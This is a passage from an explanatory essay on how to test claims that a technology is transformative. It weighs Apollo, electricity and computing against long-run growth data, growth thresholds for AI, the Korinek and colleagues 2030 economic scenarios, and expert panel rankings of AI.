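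Apollo also changed how people saw the Earth. In December 1968 the crew of Apollo 8 photographed it rising over the Moon, and many writers have credited the picture with helping the environmental movement. The first Earth Day took place 16 months later. But public concern was already growing by then, since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a widely read book about pesticides, had appeared in 1962. Membership records of environmental groups could show whether concern grew faster after the photograph. An uncrewed probe had also photographed the Earth from the Moon in 1966, and a satellite had taken a colour picture of the whole planet in 1967. People would therefore have had such a picture without Apollo's crews, though they might have responded less to one that an astronaut hadn't taken.

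Another claim is that Apollo taught firms how to manage large, complicated projects. The nearest evidence comes from Europe, where researchers in Strasbourg interviewed the European Space Agency's main contractors in the 1970s about what they had gained from its work. According to Hertzfeld, improved management accounted for 16.9 percent of the benefits and a more skilled workforce for 34.6 percent. About two-thirds of the benefits appeared outside the firms' space business.

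These judgements came from the contractors themselves, who had reason to speak well of their customer. If American contractors had learned equally useful lessons, they should have become more productive, but Kantor and Whalley found no sign that they did. One reason may be that NASA's rocket centre in Alabama wanted contractors to replace mass production, which tolerated some errors, with craftsmanship that allowed none. That makes sense for a rocket with people on board, but it would be an expensive way to make consumer goods such as washing machines. A better test would compare the civilian divisions of Apollo's contractors with similar firms that never worked for NASA.

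The space race may also have influenced schools. According to Astronomy magazine, American science lessons before the mid-1950s mostly covered everyday matters such as nutrition and how appliances work, and scientists wanted pupils to learn about experiments and data instead. Lessons changed dramatically in this period, but any effect of the space race probably came more from the shock of the Soviet satellite than from the Moon landings.

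### Apollo under the six-part test

A testable claim about Apollo needs the same six parts as one about AI. Suppose the outcome is output per hour in American private business, the size is at least 10 percent, the breadth is most major industries, and the deadline is 1990. Whether the claim is true then depends on the other two parts, the unit and the counterfactual.

| Unit that gets the credit | What would have happened without Apollo | Gain in output per hour by 1990 | Passes? |
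|---|---|---|---|
| The programme and its contractors' work | The firms do other work | None detected | No |
| The programme and all information technology | Information technology arrives two years later | About 1.4 percent | No |
| The programme and all information technology | Nobody develops information technology | About 11 percent | Yes, if most industries gained |

The second and third rows use the estimate that information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. That adds up to about 1.4 percent over two years and about 11 percent over sixteen. Both figures are high estimates of Apollo's effect, because they include all information technology, whether or not it depended on chips, and don't subtract the gains from whatever else firms would have bought with the money they spent on computers.

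Apollo can pass the test only if it gets credit for everything people later did with chips and if nobody else would have developed them. The second condition is false, since chips were on sale before Apollo ordered any. Even if chips would have arrived five years later without Apollo, the gain would be only 3.4 percent. Crediting Apollo with all of computing would also lead to double counting, since the same benefits could be credited to electricity, Minuteman and Fairchild.

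### Comparisons with AI spending

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, compared its cost as a fraction of GDP with that of Apollo and the Manhattan Project. He added that people invest this much only when they expect the result to be transformative.

The plan is much larger than Apollo in dollars, even after adjusting for inflation. Relative to the economy it is smaller, at about 0.4 percent of GDP a year compared with more than 0.7 percent for NASA at its peak. Both comparisons measure only spending, so neither gives a reason to expect a particular effect. Apollo is also an odd example of investment in transformation, because the government paid for it to beat the Soviet Union, and its contractors grew by a third or more without becoming measurably more productive.

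## Breaks in long-run growth and thresholds set in advance

A much stricter test than spending is whether a long series, such as income or life expectancy over centuries, shows a lasting change in direction when the technology arrives. The industrial revolution passes this test, but electricity and computers do not clearly pass it.

### Six measures over three thousand years

Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, describes the data behind the chart he used to explain what "transformative AI" means. It covers 1000 BCE to 2000 CE and has six measures:

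- life expectancy at birth
- GDP per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- the energy each person uses as food, fuel and raw materials
- war-making capacity, as a stand-in for technological power in general
- the share of people living in a democracy

On the chart, these measures hardly move until about 1800 and then change very quickly. Life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years before the industrial revolution and has risen by about 36 years since. In 1990 dollars, world GDP per person was between $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. The Black Death killed about 10 percent of the world's population but did not change any of these trends for long.

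A chart like this can make growth look more sudden than it was, because anything that grows at a steady percentage rate eventually looks explosive on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height, steady growth is a straight line. Muehlhauser notes in a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, that a sharp jump around 1800–70 still appears on a logarithmic scale.

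The data before 1800 are thin. Estimates of extreme poverty begin only in 1820, so Muehlhauser drew a gently sloping line for earlier centuries. He did much the same for life expectancy, based on what historians seem to believe. The figures for energy and war-making cover only the most developed regions of East and West. The chart's flatness before 1800 is therefore partly an assumption. No plausible correction would make the modern rise look small, but there may have been smaller breaks that the data cannot show.

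Income per person is also a poor guide to technology in this period. When farming improved, populations tended to grow until income per person fell back. If a new plough raises food output by 50 percent and the population grows by the same proportion, average income is unchanged, even though the land feeds more people. DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, quotes the writer Matthew Yglesias making this point about flat incomes before the industrial revolution.

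The harder problem after 1800 is working out which technologies caused the gains. The second and third industrial revolutions do not stand out on Muehlhauser's chart, but most of the gains came late. The GDP figures imply that world income per person grew by about 1.6 percent a year between 1850 and 1900 and by 2.3 percent a year in the twentieth century, and life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900. Much of the rise that seems, from the chart, to be due to the industrial revolution therefore happened while people were installing electric power. The chart shows when the line bends, but not whether it would have kept rising without later inventions. Muehlhauser assumes that the industrial revolution caused the bend and says that this is "quite plausibly wrong".

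### Two percent a year since 1870

American figures are much better, and they show no break. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that American growth has been stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Average income fell below this path in the Great Depression and recovered during the Second World War. Jones also notes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived without a lasting change in the growth rate.

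This could mean that these technologies changed little in aggregate, because people would have found other ways to grow at about the same rate, or that growth would have slowed without them. Jones suggests in a set of slides that the great ideas of the past may have kept growth from slowing. In the most pessimistic view he considers, AI is only the latest of these ideas and will keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer.

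The national series cannot show which of these readings is right because it records only total growth. Suppose that growth from other sources falls from 2 percent a year to 1.5 percent just as a new technology adds half a percentage point. Total growth stays at 2 percent, as it would if the other sources held steady and the technology added nothing. The two charts would be identical, but without the technology, people would be about a fifth poorer after 50 years in the first case and no poorer in the second.

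Moderate gains are also hard to see in a long series. Jones's chart runs from $4,000 to $64,000 on a logarithmic scale, which is four doublings. A technology that made everyone permanently 10 percent richer would raise the line by about 3 percent of the chart's height. By the latest estimate, electricity added less than 4 percent to output per hour over the 1920s, even with spillovers, which is too little to see on the chart next to the Great Depression.

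Evidence from outside the series gives some support to the second reading. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that American research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a passage quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*. To keep income growing at a constant rate, the country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years, which is about a 14-fold increase over 50 years. So steady growth has not been automatic, and it may become harder to maintain. In a paper on how growth depends on research, Jones suggests that some of the extra effort could come from AI, or from talented people whom past barriers kept out of research.

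Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, suggest how one technology after another could keep growth going. By their preliminary estimate, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Each time firms automate a task, productivity at that task begins to grow at the faster rate.

The simulations that Bekar and colleagues describe support the same conclusion. When no new general-purpose technologies arrive, the existing ones keep improving for a time, but the returns diminish and growth eventually stops. Growth resumes once new ones can arrive again. This result depends on the model's assumptions, so it shows only that a technology could sustain growth without a visible break. Bekar and colleagues also think that electricity was probably powerful enough to have a noticeable effect by itself, though such an effect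 is hard to see in Jones's chart.

None of this shows that growth needed electricity in particular, since without it the same engineers would have worked on something else. America's steady 2 percent growth is good evidence that neither electricity nor the internet permanently raised the growth rate, but it is much weaker evidence about how much poorer Americans would be without them.

### Thresholds for AI

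Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by setting a numerical threshold in advance, as Karnofsky did in the detailed version of his definition of transformative AI. AI qualifies, for example, if it can do the work that earned over half of the world's wages in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. This is a test of ability, so AI could pass it before many employers had adopted AI.

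In 2021, William Nordhaus proposed economic tests for whether the economy was approaching a singularity, a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computing can replace other inputs. If it were, several statistics should change beforehand. For example, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise, and computers and software should become a larger part of all capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

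Such tests could give early warning, but each statistic can also move for other reasons. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that American workers' share of income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Nordhaus's test requires such a fall, but the share had been falling for decades before generative AI.

The best-known threshold for growth is 30 percent a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth in world output above that rate. At 30 percent, output would double about every 2.6 years, compared with every 35 years at 2 percent.

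Davidson takes this seriously because world growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years, even though growth in the richest countries has been steady for the last 150. For most of history, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when families in richer countries became smaller. If AI could do people's work, including research, more output could again lead to more workers, because companies could build more computers.

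No past technology has raised annual growth close to 30 percent. British GDP grew by only 2.3 percent a year between 1830 and 1860. The threshold looks less extreme as a multiple of earlier growth. It is 15 times today's American rate, and the industrial revolution also multiplied the growth rate many times over, from close to zero. Still, a technology that raised growth from 2 percent to 10 percent would fail the test, even though output would double every seven years and the effect would be far greater than electricity's. AI could therefore fail the test and still be transformative in the ordinary sense.

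### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by the start of 2030. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Divide the workforce.** About 62 percent of workers are in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI affects their tasks directly and leaves other workers' tasks alone.
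2. **Calculate the productivity gain.** This depends on how many tasks AI can help with, how often people use it for them, and how much it helps.
3. **Divide the income.** When AI replaces a worker at a task, the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital. When it only assists, the worker keeps the task.
4. **Move the displaced workers.** They look for jobs, mostly in other occupations. The longer this takes, the higher unemployment is.

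The formula for the second step is roughly:

rise in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks done with AI × gain per task

In the middle scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percent. The 0.45 is a logarithmic gain, which means that AI makes the work 57 percent more productive. GDP rises by much more than 3 percent because AI also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital.

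| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | | |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | – | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results** | | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
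| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14 percent of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of those. They diverge almost entirely after 2027. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI. When they entered the answers in the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is an online version of the model in which readers can enter their own assumptions.

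#### Comparison with electricity and computing

AI would add an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the six years from the start of 2024 in the modest scenario, 1.3 in the substantial one and 4.7 in the extreme one. Electricity added about 0.4 points a year in the 1920s, its strongest decade, which is slightly more than AI would add in the modest scenario. Information technology added 1.5 points a year between 1995 and 2004. These comparisons are rough because the historical figures include returns that the same investment might have earned elsewhere.

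Korinek and colleagues describe AI in the substantial scenario as more significant than the internet. By 2030, that would be true of its pace but not yet of its total effect. AI would add 3.4 percentage points to growth in the final year, and growth would exceed the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, at the peak of the dot-com boom. But the total gain of 8.3 percent would be smaller than the 13 or 14 percent that information technology contributed in its best nine years.

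Only the extreme scenario, with growth of 15.4 percent a year, would be obvious on a chart of long-run growth. A single year at 5.4 percent might be a recovery from a recession, and growth of 2.4 percent would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. In official figures, which begin in 1929, American GDP has grown faster than 15.4 percent a year only during the Second World War. That rate is still about half of Davidson's threshold.

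#### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The results also depend heavily on assumptions unrelated to AI's abilities. In the extreme scenario, if capital were hard to expand, GDP would be 21 percent higher and average wages 9 percent lower. If investors could supply any amount of capital at the usual return, GDP would be 43 percent higher and average wages 30 percent higher. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment would be only 3.1 percent, but cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than without AI. A threshold based on unemployment alone could therefore miss a very large shock.

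Another important assumption is how easily one task can replace another. Jones expects what he calls weak links to slow any acceleration. He takes the idea from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and would have done so even if every other part had worked perfectly. Similarly, the tasks that AI cannot do may limit output, however good it is at the rest.

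According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19 percent. A standard formula gives the same figure:

output compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − s)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of inputs that AI provides in unlimited amounts, and σ measures how easily tasks can replace one another. With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, output rises by 19 percent. With σ = 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, output doubles. The formula probably understates the gain, because it assumes that people replaced by AI do not move to other tasks. The result depends heavily on σ, and Korinek and colleagues report that estimates of it range from below one to above one.

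The model leaves out advances in robotics and any loop in which AI research leads to better AI. Because improvement in AI is assumed, the model cannot produce the kind of acceleration that Davidson discusses and is not evidence against it. Axios also notes that the scenarios omit political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres, and catastrophic risks from AI.

The scenarios are better thresholds than most because they have a date, a size and an explicit counterfactual. Korinek and colleagues expect future data to show which one is closest, but those data have to be measured on the same basis as the scenarios. The scenarios start with labour's share of income at 60 percent, a conventional round figure, while the figure Axios reports is already 53 percent. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the economy had passed the substantial scenario and was halfway to the extreme one.

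The productivity formula also shows the weakness of Karnofsky's wage test. Suppose AI could do half of all work, measured by pay, but people used it for only a tenth of that work, and the gain was the modest scenario's 0.30. TFP would rise by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3, or less than 1 percent. AI would be at the test's threshold while having almost no effect on the economy.

### Experts' rankings of AI

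Some researchers have asked experts to rank AI against earlier technologies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the largest such effort, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

The panel used a ten-point "technological Richter scale" devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, according to the podcast SuperDataScience. Level eight is a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the automobile. Level nine is for those that changed the course of human history, such as the printing press or the industrial revolution. The experts' most common prediction was that AI would reach level eight by 2040, and they gave it about a one in three chance of reaching level nine. On average, they gave a 63 percent chance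 that AI would reach at least level eight, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports.

These figures are useful as a summary of opinion, but the scale lacks clear anchors. Silver defines his levels by example, and nobody has measured how far apart they are, whereas each step on the real Richter scale means ten times as much ground movement, as measured by instruments. The two examples for level nine, printing and the industrial revolution, are especially hard to reconcile, because the industrial revolution is the one great break in Muehlhauser's chart and printing arrived during the flat part. An expert who thinks AI will resemble printing would give the same answer as one who thinks it will resemble the industrial revolution, even though they expect very different futures.

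The year 2040 is 18 years after the release of ChatGPT. In 1900, 18 years after Edison opened the Pearl Street power station, electricity supplied only about 5 percent of the power for American factories. The description of level eight also leaves unclear whether experts should compare AI in 2040 with electricity in 1900, which would be a very low standard, or with everything electricity has done since, which would be a very high one.

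Small differences in wording can also change what a survey measures. Another question in the panel asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a particular scenario. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The institute first reported such answers as probabilities, but corrected the report after readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected. An expert could think rapid progress very likely and still expect most colleagues to describe it differently.

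Asking the same people again partly remedies a vague scale, because their answers can still show a change of mind. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later round in which the panel again forecast AI's overall impact on society. A better remedy is to define the comparison. In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, Karl Whelan of University College Dublin asked whether AI was a greater leap than the internet, which he said had raised productivity substantially for a few years before the effect apparently faded. People who disagree with that description still know what AI would have to do to count as a greater leap.

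### Changes that growth figures miss

A more basic limitation of all the growth thresholds is that a technology can change politics, war or social life without changing growth much. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example. Bekar and colleagues give the much older examples of writing, which allowed complex societies and cities to develop in Mesopotamia, and bronze, which made organised warfare and multi-city empires possible and helped move political authority from the temple to the crown. They accept that no formal model of general-purpose technologies yet produces such results, and rely on historical evidence instead.

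*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* acknowledges that AI could transform the geopolitical balance of power, the value of education and much else, but it focuses on output, wages and labour's share of income because these are among the clearest and best-studied effects. This focus may also miss gains in health. Conversable Economist suggests that longer, healthier lives could be worth more to people than AI's whole effect on GDP.

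Even in the extreme scenario, GDP growth would poorly describe what had happened. The economy would be about a third larger, but workers as a group would earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income would be 45 percent instead of 60. All the extra income would go to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the income of cognitive workers would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, about as much as the government spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Whether a government made those transfers could matter more to most people than whether growth was 10 or 15 percent.

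Muehlhauser's chart covers more than GDP, including democracy and military power, but it is limited to what historians can count. He found no usable long-run series for happiness or the strength of communities. He thinks the share of people in slavery would measure political freedom better than democracy does, but he could not find enough data to chart it. He guesses that the slavery share did not closely follow the other measures until about 1900. If so, one of the largest changes in how people lived is missing from the chart and would not have shown up as a break in average income either.
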